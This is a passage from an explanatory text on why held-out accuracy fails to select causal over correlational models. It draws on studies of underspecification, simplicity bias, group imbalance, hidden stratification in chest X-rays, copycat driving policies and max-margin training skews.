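On unaltered images the ResNet-50 copies scored 75.9% ± 0.11, so a developer would treat them as the same model. On pixelated images the standard deviation was about twenty times as large, and scores within two standard deviations of the average ranged from about 15% to 24%. The scores on unaltered images did not reliably predict which copies would score best on any of the corruptions. On ObjectNet the spread was smaller, and the BiT copies' scores correlated moderately with their ordinary test scores (a rank correlation of 0.47).

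Repeated training can miss weaknesses that all the copies share. The average ResNet-50 lost 56 points on pixelated images, and all 50 copies shared most of that loss. Pixelation removes some information, which would hurt any model. The copies may also have learned to rely on the same fragile features, in which case repeating the training would not reveal models that rely on others. D'Amour and colleagues consider their estimates conservative because they mostly varied the seed, while developers also make many other arbitrary choices.

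### When a hospital orders a blood test

D'Amour and colleagues found a medical counterpart to the red tag in the hospital records that a model uses to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Every six hours, the model estimates whether the injury will occur within the next 48 hours. The data covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition from the level of creatinine in the blood. Most patients have it measured in the morning as part of a large routine set of tests, while patients who need closer watching may have extra measurements at other times, often with a smaller set. The time of a test and the tests ordered with it therefore indicate how worried the staff are.

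The researchers trained 15 versions of the model, with five random seeds for each of three network types. The versions scored between 34.59 and 36.61 out of 100 on a measure of accuracy when tested on held-out records. The researchers then shifted each patient's record by a fixed number of hours, and in a further test also removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy fell and varied more between versions, especially after both changes. The changes had very different effects on two versions that differed only in their seed. Most of the decisions that changed in one version were about different patients or moments from those that changed in the other.

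The changes did not perfectly isolate the hospital's habits, since kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests contain some medical information. But in a preliminary experiment, a version trained without any record of the time reached the same held-out accuracy, whereas removing asthma from the pneumonia model could have lowered its score.

The researchers found similar variation in two other areas:

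- They trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set.
- They trained 100 versions of a language model to work out whom a pronoun refers to, and accuracy was always between 96.0% and 96.5%. They also measured how closely each version's use of gender followed the share of women in each occupation. That correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 and had almost no relation to accuracy.

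The small sample of 287 images from the new camera could explain part of the variation there, but a statistical comparison that accounted for sample size still favoured a real difference. The pronoun results are more relevant to distinguishing causes from correlates, because the sentences contained enough grammatical evidence to determine the answer without gender.

### Can the data show which feature is the cause?

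Observational data sometimes contain evidence about causal direction, so enough data might distinguish the two models. Some of this evidence comes from conditional independence. In the original example, C → Y → S, exposure (C) and the tag (S) are correlated. The correlation disappears among patients who are all ill, or all well, because the staff tag patients only for being ill.

The reversed chain S → Y → C implies the same pattern, and so does C ← Y → S, in which illness causes both other variables. Graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. The graph C → Y ← S is not equivalent to these three. In it, exposure and the tag are separate causes of illness, so they are unrelated among patients as a whole but generally related among those who are ill. If we found that pattern in the records, we could conclude that exposure and the tag both cause illness, provided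 that no unrecorded variable affects two of the three and no influences happen to cancel out exactly.

Causal discovery algorithms either test for such patterns directly or give each graph a score for how well it fits. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) notes that both kinds of method identify a graph only up to Markov equivalence. To see why a score cannot do better, suppose we score predictions of the whole record rather than of the label alone. The three equivalent graphs break the probability of a record into different factors:

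- C → Y → S gives P(C) P(Y|C) P(S|Y)
- S → Y → C gives P(S) P(Y|S) P(C|Y)
- C ← Y → S gives P(Y) P(C|Y) P(S|Y)

Each product equals P(C,Y) P(Y,S) / P(Y) by the definition of conditional probability. The three graphs therefore give every possible record the same probability once they are fitted to the same data, so they have the same likelihood on any held-out set. The table gives the log loss in bits per patient for the original running example, with enough training data to estimate each factor accurately.

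| Graph | Log loss for the whole record | Log loss for the label, given C and S |
|---|---|---|
| C → Y → S | 2.19 | 0.36 |
| S → Y → C | 2.19 | 0.36 |
| C ← Y → S | 2.19 | 0.36 |
| C → Y ← S | 2.36 | 0.36 |

Scoring the whole record rules out C → Y ← S, a graph in which exposure and the tag are unrelated, because the two agree for 74% of patients. This is the only evidence about direction in these records. An ordinary held-out score leaves it out because it measures only predictions of the label, on which all four graphs tie.

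Assumptions about noise can sometimes separate equivalent graphs. Let X be the roll of a die, and let Y be X plus 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. The difference Y − X is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever X is. In the other direction, the number of possible X values depends on Y. If Y is 1, X must be 1, but if Y is 4, X could be 3 or 4. If we assume that an effect equals a function of its cause plus independent noise, we can infer that X causes Y. *A Survey of Methods, Challenges and Perspectives in Causality* (2023) calls a graph identifiable when it is the only one that matches the data, and noise of this kind can make a graph identifiable.

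The method fails in some cases. The best known is a linear relationship between normally distributed variables, where the errors are independent of the input in both directions. It also fails in the running example, where illness differs from exposure for 20% of both the exposed and the unexposed, and exposure differs from illness for 20% of both the ill and the well. Even where the method works, it relies on how the errors vary with the input. The held-out score averages the errors, so it does not show whether they depend on the input.

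### The causal hierarchy theorem

All these methods add assumptions to the data. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that little would follow from the data without them. The hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, has three layers of questions: seeing, such as P(Y | X); doing, such as P(Y | do(X)); and imagining, which covers counterfactuals.

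They place supervised learning in the layer of seeing. Their causal hierarchy theorem states that, for almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer is not enough to answer every question in the layers above it. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. There are no exceptions between the layers of seeing and doing.

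Part of the proof shows that any related recorded variables can also be modeled as merely correlated, with a single unrecorded variable setting all of them and none affecting any other. This model produces exactly the same records as the true one, so without further assumptions, the records can never establish that any recorded feature causes the label.

Bareinboim and colleagues also give an example in which the records seem to show that a treatment does nothing. Half of the patients receive it, and half of each group recover. One explanation is that the treatment has no effect. Another is that it would cure a quarter of all patients, none of whom receive it. Both explanations fit the records perfectly, but giving everyone the treatment would leave the recovery rate at 50% under the first and raise it to 75% under the second.

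The theorem also applies to more flexible models. In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) build structural causal models out of neural networks and prove that these can represent any structural causal model whose observed variables take finitely many values. Such a network can still match all the observations and give wrong answers about interventions, because other networks match the same observations but give different answers. Xia and colleagues therefore assume a causal graph, and their method determines whether the graph and the data together are enough to answer a given question.

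Causal discovery is still possible despite the theorem, as Bareinboim and colleagues say. With mild assumptions, such as that influences do not cancel exactly, a developer can often recover parts of the causal graph from observational data. But the developer has to make those assumptions and run the tests that use them, and choosing the model with the best held-out score involves neither step.

### Would the simplest model be the causal one?

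Training is more likely to produce some tied models than others. Networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and many researchers think this simplicity bias helps explain why networks do well on new data. If the true mechanism is simple, this bias might also favour the causal model.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested which features neural networks use when several predict the label perfectly. They measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight cuts separate the classes. A simple feature needs one cut, while a complex feature needs four or six because the classes alternate in five or seven bands. After training a network, they shuffled one feature's values between test examples. If accuracy fell to 50%, the network depended entirely on that feature, and if accuracy did not change, the network did not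 use it.

The networks used only the simple feature, even when the data contained 249 complex ones. Without the simple feature, the same kinds of network learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex features were not too hard to learn. Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a small network with one simple feature and one three-band feature. After a few training steps, its weights on the simple feature have grown much larger, while its weights on the three-band feature have hardly changed.

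They repeated the test with images that each had a handwritten digit above a photograph, either a 0 above a car or a 1 above a truck. Four well-known network designs reached 100% accuracy without using the photograph. One of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. If the digit had been added by a photographer and was only correlated with the type of vehicle, all four networks would have been correlational models with perfect held-out scores.

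In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label correctly only 95% of the time, while each complex feature still predicted it perfectly. The networks again used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on test data. The researchers had tried many training settings and kept those with the best validation accuracy. They would have selected a perfect model, but training never produced one.

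Shah and colleagues designed these data sets so that they could define simplicity exactly, and they only conjecture that their results extend to real data. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) also note that the earlier evidence came from partly artificial data, and they give a more general definition and proof for small networks. The 2020 experiments also do not show whether causal features are usually simple or complex. In a photograph of a cow, the green of the pasture is probably easier to learn than the shape of the animal, but correlates need not be simpler than causes.

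Later work supports a more mixed view. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares ordinary gradient descent with Muon, a training method that learns different features more evenly. The training images were handwritten digits with an extra pixel that predicted the label but would not do so elsewhere. Gradient descent did better than Muon when the pixel was faint, because its simplicity bias favoured the digit, but worse when the pixel was bright, because the same bias then favoured the pixel.

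Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict which feature wins. They treat training as an attempt to describe the labels in as few bits as possible. For N training examples, a model costs

L + N × d

where L is the number of bits needed to describe the model itself, and d is the average number of extra bits per label that it needs compared with the best possible predictions. A simple correlate has a small L, so it wins when N is small. A more complex causal model overtakes it only if it predicts better and N is large enough:

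N > (L_causal − L_correlate) / (d_correlate − d_causal)

If the causal model takes 5,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.25 bits per label, for example, it wins after 20,000 examples. If the two predict equally well, there is no saving, so the simpler model wins however much data there is, whether or not it is the causal one.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on a version of Coloured MNIST, where colour is easier to learn than shape. Each image could also carry one of many watermark patterns, which were hard to learn but revealed the environment it came from. With few examples the networks relied on colour, and with more they switched to shape. When the watermarks predicted the label better than shape did, simplicity bias kept networks with a moderate amount of data using shape, the causal feature, but networks with a lot of data switched to the watermarks. Across the experiments,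 the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

That strongly supports the theory on this task, but Marty and colleagues assume features that can be separated cleanly and expect real tasks to be messier. The theory also gives no general reason to trust the simplest model. To know whether simplicity favours the causal feature, a developer must already know which feature is causal and how hard each one is to learn.

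It also explains why retraining with new seeds can miss the problem. If one feature is much simpler than the others, every copy will use it, and the copies will agree on any stress test. The four networks that did not use the photographs would have looked consistent.

D'Amour and colleagues recommend adding requirements that suit the application, such as a causal graph or a limit on certain features, and using them to choose among the high-scoring models. They expect this to reduce accuracy only slightly when the models are tied, as in the kidney experiment without the time of day. They advise against simply averaging all the tied models, since some may be poor. Another approach is to train a varied collection of models and then pick one. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) lists this among attempts to counter simplicity bias. A varied collection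 is more likely to include a model that relies on causes, but if its members have equal held-out scores, the developer needs other evidence to identify that model.

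## How imbalance in the test set hides the failure

A held-out test set from the first hospital contains evidence against the tag rule. In the original running example, the tag disagrees with illness for 100 of every 1,000 patients, and the tag rule is wrong about all of them. The exposure rule is right about 80 of those 100. A developer who looked only at these patients would choose the exposure rule, but the usual score averages over all 1,000, so the other 900 determine most of it.

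### Rare labels and rare combinations

Class imbalance means one class is rare. If 1% of patients have a disease, a model that labels everyone healthy is right 99% of the time. The usual remedy is balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on each class. This model's balanced accuracy is 50%.

*Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models for Central Venous Catheter Assessment* compares intensive-care doctors with language models that also accept images. One task was to spot signs of pneumothorax, in which air between the lung and the chest wall can make the lung collapse. The models' balanced accuracy averaged 0.500, the score a model would get by giving every X-ray the same answer. Few X-rays showed these signs, so this figure is uncertain. Across the study's tasks, though, the gap between doctors and models was clearest on measures that account for imbalance.

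Group imbalance means that some combination of label and correlate is rare. In the running example, 1,000 patients fall into four groups:

| | Tagged | Not tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 450 | 50 |
| Well | 50 | 450 |

The majority groups are the 900 patients whose tag matches whether they are ill, and the minority groups are the other 100. The classes are balanced, with 500 patients ill and 500 well, so the tag rule's balanced accuracy equals its ordinary accuracy, 90%.

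Balancing the labels would not help either if they were unequal. It changes the ratio of ill to well patients but not the share of tagged patients within each label. If only one patient in ten were ill and the staff still tagged 90% of the ill and 10% of the well, the tag rule's balanced accuracy would again be 90%.

### What a failed group costs

Average accuracy weights the accuracy on each group by the group's share of the test set. If the minority groups together have a share q, then

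accuracy = (1 − q) × majority accuracy + q × minority accuracy

Getting every minority case wrong therefore lowers accuracy by at most q. If the minority is 1% of the test set, a model that gets all of it wrong and everything else right still scores 99%.

By the formula, one point of accuracy gained on the majority offsets a loss of (1 − q)/q points on the minority, which is 9 points when q is 10% and 99 points when q is 1%. The tag rule is 20 points ahead of the exposure rule on the majority (100% against 80%) and 80 points behind on the minority (0% against 80%). It therefore scores higher overall, and is selected, when one majority point offsets more than four minority points, which happens when q is below 20%.

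If the tag agrees with illness in a share p of the test cases, the tag rule scores p. The exposure rule scores 80% whatever p is, because its errors are independent of the staff's. A developer who picks the higher score therefore picks the tag rule when p is above 0.8 and the exposure rule when p is below it, so the choice depends on the make-up of the test set even though the rules stay the same.

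### Balancing the groups

In a group-balanced test set, all four groups are the same size. The developer could keep the 100 minority patients and draw 50 at random from each majority group, or keep all 1,000 patients and count each majority patient one ninth as much. Either way, the tag rule scores 50% and the exposure rule still scores 80%.

On such a test set, the tag carries no information about illness, because half of both the tagged and untagged patients are ill. It also doesn't improve predictions that already use exposure. Using only causes therefore no longer increases log loss, whereas it added 0.36 bits in the collected data.

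So a held-out set can select the causal model, but only if the developer has already judged which correlate is causal and balanced the other one. The records don't contain the knowledge needed to make that judgement. If the developer balanced exposure against illness, rather than balancing the tag against it, the exposure rule would score 50% and the tag rule 90%. And if the causal arrows ran the other way, as with the contaminated blanket and the rash, balancing S would lead the developer to reject the causal model.

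Balancing also needs some minority cases. If the tag always agrees with illness, the minority groups are empty, and no choice of weights can fill them.

### Too few cases to score

A balanced score depends heavily on a small number of cases. If a model's true accuracy on a group is a, its measured accuracy on n cases from that group has a standard error of

√( a(1 − a) / n )

With ten test cases from a group and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 13 percentage points, so a measured score of 70% or 90% would not be surprising. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 400 cases. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the test set needs about 40,000 cases in total.

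A very rare group may not appear in the test set at all. If it makes up 0.1% of the data, a random test set of 1,000 examples has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none of it.

This noise matters little when one model fails completely. With ten minority patients, the tag rule gets none right and the exposure rule gets about eight, so even a tiny sample is enough to tell them apart. Choosing between models that each rely partly on the correlate is much harder.

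Delzer and Bender (2026) ran into both situations in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. For each of four image tasks, they collected 1,000 images. Each label and each value of the correlate made up half of the images, but the four combinations of label and correlate had shares of 49%, 1%, 1% and 49%. They used 800 images for training and 200 for validation, which left two validation images in each minority group. They trained a standard image network on each task, kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, and tested it on a larger set with many more minority images.

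| Label | Correlate | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy, average of the four groups | Test accuracy, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 97.5% | 51.1% | 1.8% |
| Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 94.0% | 51.3% | 7.3% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 92.0% | 72.7% | 38.2% |
| Cancer in a tissue sample | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 99.0% | 55.3% | 9.2% |

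A rule that used only the correlate would score 98% in validation and 50% when averaged across the groups. Three of the four networks come close to these scores. The network for blond hair does better, probably because gender is harder to recognise than a watermark or a colour cast.

Scoring the groups separately in validation would have revealed the failure in all four networks, but would not have measured it reliably. The cancer network misclassified two of the 200 validation images, both from the same minority group, and got both images in the other minority group right. Its average accuracy over the groups was therefore 75% in validation, about 20 points higher than on the larger test set.

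Delzer and Bender then tried several methods of correcting the networks and chose the settings with the best average group accuracy in validation. One method, P-ClArC, estimates how a chosen layer of the network encodes the correlate and removes that component. For the square task, the same layer was best in validation and in testing. For a version of the blond-hair task with only one rare group, the first layer was best in validation, but the sixth was best in testing.

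Their explanation is that an extensive search over settings may turn up a model that gets the few minority images right by luck. A model that classifies half of all minority images correctly has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four in the validation set right. If a developer tries 50 such models and their results are independent, there is a 96% chance that at least one gets all four right. The search may also reject a better model because one of the four images is unusual.

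Most of the correction methods also need to know which group each image belongs to. Delzer and Bender tried to infer this with SpRAy, a technique that clusters images by which parts influenced the network's prediction. SpRAy worked well for the squares. In the blond-hair task, the clusters often followed background colour instead of gender, and in the cancer task they reflected a black bar that covered part of some images. On a fifth task, which used microscope images of ovarian follicles, the inferred groups were so unreliable that choosing one method's settings by validation score was hardly better than choosing them at random.

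Delzer and Bender deliberately used scarce data and tested only one network design. Model selection should be much more reliable with hundreds of minority-class images, which many earlier studies had. But they argue that scarce data are common in medicine, where choosing the wrong model has serious consequences.

### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

Medical image datasets also contain important subgroups that nobody has recorded. Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, call this hidden stratification. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several visibly different conditions, and a model can do badly on one of them without lowering its overall score much.

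Their main example is a network that detects pneumothorax, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the condition by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. The drain shows up clearly on an X-ray, but it is a result of the diagnosis, not a sign of the disease. A radiologist reviewing the network's mistakes noticed that many of the cases it missed had no drain. He then labelled the test images for drains and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax cases.

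| Test images | AUC | Share of positive predictions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | |
| With a chest drain | 0.94 | 90% |
| Without a chest drain | 0.77 | 60% |

The overall AUC of 0.87 matched previously published results, so nobody would have suspected a problem from it. But the network was worse at detecting a pneumothorax in untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis because the condition can be fatal, than in patients with a drain, who were already receiving treatment and were in little danger.

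The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 doesn't measure only the model's reliance on the drain. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that small untreated pneumothoraces are subtle enough for radiologists to miss, so those cases would be harder for any model. Separating the two explanations would require comparing images that differ only in whether a drain is present.

The same paper describes a network for detecting hip fractures that had an AUC of 0.994. It detected 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total, so the 8-point shortfall on them lowered the overall detection rate by only about half a point.

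Hidden stratification does not always cause such failures. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues tested another pneumothorax network, which they describe as comprehensively trained. Its overall AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form. They found no clinically significant drop in performance, which they set at a difference in AUC of more than 0.05, in any subgroup they examined. They could establish this only because they had defined the subgroups beforehand.

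That requirement is hard to meet in general. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* advises developers to test separately on relevant subsets, which requires records of which image belongs to which subset. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures do not always correspond to the information developers have. For example, hospitals usually record a patient's age and sex, but a collection of X-rays may not record whether a patient had a chest drain.

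Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to look for unrecorded groups:

- Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label the test images accordingly, but they may leave one out.
- A reviewer can search the model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did, but may not recognise a rare one.
- An algorithm can cluster the test images by the network's internal features, and a person can then inspect the clusters with many errors.

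Clustering partly separated the images with drains from those without. Among the pneumothorax cases, 84% of the images in a cluster with few errors showed a drain, compared with 17% in a cluster with many. On a set of bone X-rays, the same procedure failed to separate out the joint disease that the network often missed. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests that clustering may fail because training encourages a network to discard variation that is irrelevant to the label, such as differences in how an image was taken. The internal features may then no longer show the difference that causes the errors.

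### Copying the last action

In driving data, the rare cases are the moments when the driver does something new. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car that waits at a red light and sets off when the light turns green. Suppose the record contains only two actions, braking and accelerating. A rule that repeats the driver's previous action is right at every moment except when the light changes. If the rule drives the car, it repeats its own previous action, so the car never moves.

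Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem. It is a common form of the causal confusion that de Haan and colleagues studied with the brake light, but it can arise even when the previous action isn't added to the input. A network that sees several recent camera images can infer that action from how the view has changed.

They looked for copying in six simulated robots by testing how well a robot's earlier actions predicted its next one. In all six tasks, the trained network's actions were more predictable than those of the expert it had learned from. For Hopper, the one-legged robot, the prediction error was about eight times smaller for the network than for the expert. The more predictable a network's actions were compared with its expert's, the less reward it tended to earn.

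Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, worked out roughly when copying wins. Let ε be the share of moments at which the expert's action changes, and suppose the copycat has an error of 1 at those moments and 0 at all others. Its average error is then ε. Training prefers the copycat to the policy that drives best whenever

error of the best-driving policy > ε

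With plenty of data, the same is true of the validation error. The condition matches the one for the two hospital rules, where the tag rule wins if its error, 1 − p, is below the exposure rule's 20%. Wen and colleagues say their argument is not fully rigorous, because some other policy might drive well and fit the data better than the copycat.

Their remedy is to give more weight to keyframes, the moments at which copying fails. They first train a small network to predict each action from the previous actions alone. Its error at each moment determines how much that moment counts when they train the driving network. They tested this in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The table gives the percentage of test drives completed, with the standard deviation in brackets. The second column shows the results when they withheld the car's speed from the networks.

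| Driver | Speed given | Speed withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Current image only | 42.7 (8.7) | 9.2 (2.4) |
| Recent images | 33.0 (4.2) | 25.7 (1.0) |
| Recent images, more weight on keyframes | 43.4 (0.8) | 36.8 (5.8) |
| Recent images, more weight on rare types of action | 20.3 (5.8) | 14.7 (1.8) |

The last row shows a standard remedy for class imbalance, which produced worse driving than no weighting. Whether an action differs from the previous one matters more here than its type. Moments when a driver starts to brake are rare, even if braking is common in the data.

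When the networks received the speed as input, weighting the keyframes raised the completion rate by about 10 points over the unweighted driver with recent images. But the keyframe-weighted driver had a slightly higher average validation error, because its errors were much smaller at the keyframes and slightly larger at the far more numerous other moments. A developer choosing by validation error would have kept the worse driver. Without the speed input, the keyframe-weighted driver had the lowest error both at the keyframes and elsewhere, so choosing by average validation error would have led to the right driver.

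Keyframe weighting avoids the labelling problem that the chest drains posed, because the correlate is the previous action, which every recording contains. But Wen and colleagues still had to know that the network was copying the previous action. The method also has to be tuned, because with too much weight on the keyframes the car sometimes failed even to stay in its lane.

Even when tuned, keyframe weighting reduces the copying but doesn't eliminate it. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) reports a test in which the researchers altered the recent images to make it seem that the car had been standing still. In nearly half of the cases, the driver trained without weighting ignored the current scene and stayed where it was. The driver trained with keyframe weighting did so less often.

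## How imbalance in the training data favours the correlate

ERM minimises an average loss, so the 900 patients whose tag matches their illness together count nine times as much in training as the 100 whose tag does not. In the running example, a model trained by ERM would rely on the tag anyway, because the tag is the better predictor. But networks also rely on correlates when the training data contains many counterexamples, and even when the causal feature would classify every example correctly.

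### Memorising the exceptions

A real hospital record contains much more than exposure and a tag. It may list the patient's age, address and dozens of test results, and some combination of these will identify almost any patient. A model with enough adjustable weights can use them to memorise individual patients, which does not improve its predictions for anyone else.

Such a model can reach zero training error by following the tag and memorising the 100 patients for whom the tag is wrong, or by following exposure and memorising the 200 for whom exposure is wrong. If training favours the solution with less to memorise, the model will follow the tag. The memorised details do not help with new patients, so the model will misjudge most of those with a misleading tag.

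Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, proposed this explanation after comparing models of different sizes on two image datasets. A model is overparameterised if it has more than enough weights to fit every training example. The datasets have since become standard benchmarks:

- In Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of land or water, so that the background matched the bird in 95% of the training images.
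- In CelebA, a collection of photographs of celebrities, the task is to say whether a person is blond. Gender is the correlate, and blond men are the smallest group.

Waterbirds has 4,795 training images. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists two majority groups of 3,498 and 1,057 images and two minority groups of 184 and 56. The smallest group is waterbirds on land.

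Sagawa and colleagues measured worst-group error, the error rate on the group where a model does worst. Ordinary ERM had high worst-group error at every model size, so they mainly studied reweighting, which divides each example's loss by its group's share of the training data so that all four groups contribute equally to the average. For CelebA they trained an image network at widths from 1 to 96. For Waterbirds they passed the images through a fixed, pretrained network and fitted a logistic regression to between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its outputs.

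| Worst-group error on test images | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ERM, any size | over 50% | about 44% |
| Reweighted, best small model | 25.6% | 26.6% |
| Reweighted, models with zero training error | over 60% | 42.4% at best |

Average error fell as the models grew, so a developer who looked only at the average would have chosen a large one. The large models classified every minority image in the training set correctly but failed on many new ones, as we would expect if they had memorised the training images. The best small models could not fit every training image, and their worst-group training error was 12.4% and 17.7%, but they did better than the large models on new minority images.

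The researchers used a simulation to vary the imbalance directly. Each of 3,000 training examples had 100 noisy numbers that reflected the label and 100 much less noisy numbers that reflected the correlate. The correlate agreed with the label in 90% of examples. A small model achieved the lowest worst-group error, 28.5%, while large models levelled off at around 55%. A large model did best when the researchers replaced the correlate's numbers with pure noise, and also when they kept the correlate but made it agree with the label only 50% of the time. In this simulation, larger models did worse only if the groups were unbalanced enough and the correlate's numbers were sufficiently less noisy than the causal feature's.

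Sagawa and colleagues also proved a version of the result for linear models with noise features that are useful only for memorising examples. Each memorised example requires more weight on these features. The squared size of the weights therefore grows with the number of minority examples if the model follows the correlate, and with the total number of examples if it follows a noisy causal feature. Training ends at the smallest weights that fit every training example, so it favours the correlate. With about one minority example in 2,000, the worst-group error can be at least two thirds for a sufficiently large model, but stays below a quarter for a small reweighted model.

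The proof assumes that the causal feature is noisy. If exposure always led to illness, a model that predicted illness from exposure would not need to memorise anyone. The researchers acknowledge that other data sets may not fit this assumption. In Waterbirds, for example, a bird's appearance is presumably always enough to tell whether it is a waterbird.

### When the causal feature is never wrong

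In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) studied tasks in which the causal feature predicts the label perfectly and a straight boundary is enough to separate the classes. A model doesn't need the correlate to classify the examples in these tasks, and simplicity bias doesn't favour it. They found two mechanisms, geometric skew and statistical skew, that still cause training to produce models that rely on the correlate.

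A small example shows the first. Suppose that a blood measurement x defines the illness, so that x is positive in everyone who is ill and negative in everyone who is well. Let y be 1 for ill patients and −1 for the others, and let s be 1 for patients with a tag and −1 for those without. A linear classifier computes the score

a·x + b·s

and predicts illness if the score is positive. With a = 1 and b = 0, it uses only the causal feature and is always right.

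Many other choices of a and b also fit the training data. If gradient descent runs long enough on the usual loss, it approaches the max-margin classifier, which leaves the widest possible gap between the two classes. This is the classifier with the smallest a² + b² for which

y(a·x + b·s) ≥ 1

holds for every training patient. Only the patients closest to the boundary matter, because the others satisfy the condition more easily.

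Now suppose that the 900 majority patients include some borderline cases, with x = 0.5 for the mildest illness and x = −0.5 for the least healthy of the well. The 100 minority patients happen to include no borderline cases, and their closest values are 2 and −2. The conditions are then:

- 0.5a + b ≥ 1 for the majority
- 2a − b ≥ 1 for the minority

A classifier that ignores the tag needs a = 2, so a² + b² = 4. The smallest possible total is 1, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6, so the max-margin classifier uses the tag even though x alone would have been enough. In the second hospital, most ill patients have no tag. An ill patient there with x = 0.5 and no tag would score 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the classifier would wrongly predict that the patient is well.

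If the minority had included borderline patients too, its condition would have been 0.5a − b ≥ 1, and the best solution would have been a = 2 and b = 0. The classifier uses the tag only because the larger group contains harder cases, a difference called the geometric skew. This skew can arise even if the two groups do not differ in kind, because a sample of 900 is more likely than a sample of 100 to contain an unusually hard case.

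Nagarajan and colleagues found the same pattern in images of handwritten digits and in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The more images they used, the larger the weights a max-margin classifier needed to separate them. They take this as an observed fact, though they suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder images. Let r be the size of the weights needed to separate the minority with causal features alone, divided by the size needed for the whole training set. They prove that, for a correlate with values 1 and −1, roughly

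1 − 2√r ≤ b ≤ 1/r − 1

In the blood-test example r is 0.25, so the bounds only place b between 0 and 3. They are more informative when r is near 0 or 1. When the minority is tiny, r is close to 0 and b must be close to 1 or larger. When the groups are equally hard to separate, r is close to 1 and b must be close to 0.

Statistical skew can arise without any difference in difficulty. Suppose that x is exactly 1 for every ill patient and −1 for every well one. The max-margin classifier then gives the tag no weight (b = 0), however often the tag agrees with illness. But gradient descent starts from zero weights, where every patient has the same influence on the first step. If the tag agrees with illness in 90% of patients, that step raises a in proportion to 1 and b in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the tag starts with 80% as much weight as the blood test.

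With an exponential loss, exp(−y × score), b stops growing at ½ ln(0.9/0.1), or about 1.1, where the gradient from the badly fitted minority balances the gradient from the majority. After that, the tag loses influence only because a keeps growing, with the logarithm of training time. With a step size of 1, a reaches ten times b after about 100,000 steps and twenty times b after about 6 billion, which is longer than anyone trains. In this example b always stays below a, so a misleading tag weakens the score without reversing it, but a patient with a weaker blood result in the new environment could still be misclassified.

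Nagarajan and colleagues tested statistical skew on its own in neural networks. They made two copies of each training image, one with a correlate that matched the label and one with a correlate that did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicates add no harder cases, so they leave the geometry unchanged. On handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, networks trained with the duplicates made more errors than those trained without them when the researchers changed the correlate at test time.

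Both skews can therefore occur even when the causal feature alone would classify perfectly, and statistical skew does not require the majority to contain harder cases. On these easy tasks, linear models stop relying on the correlate when both skews are absent. Nagarajan and colleagues expect other causes of failure in real tasks, where features are harder to separate. In one of their experiments, most photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and a few had a greenish one, but the tint was uncorrelated with the label. A network's accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when every test image was greenish.

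### Reweighting or discarding the majority

A developer can balance a dataset by giving each majority patient one ninth of the weight or by keeping only one ninth of the majority patients. This choice makes little difference in a test set, but in training it can determine which feature the model uses.

Reweighting fails in the blood-test example because the max-margin conditions apply to every patient, regardless of the patient's weight. If the developer multiplies the minority's loss by nine, the solution is still a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. Sagawa and colleagues point out that the same holds for any linear model that can fit all its training data, because long training leads to the max-margin classifier with or without the weights. A small model, by contrast, has to make some errors, and the weights affect which ones.

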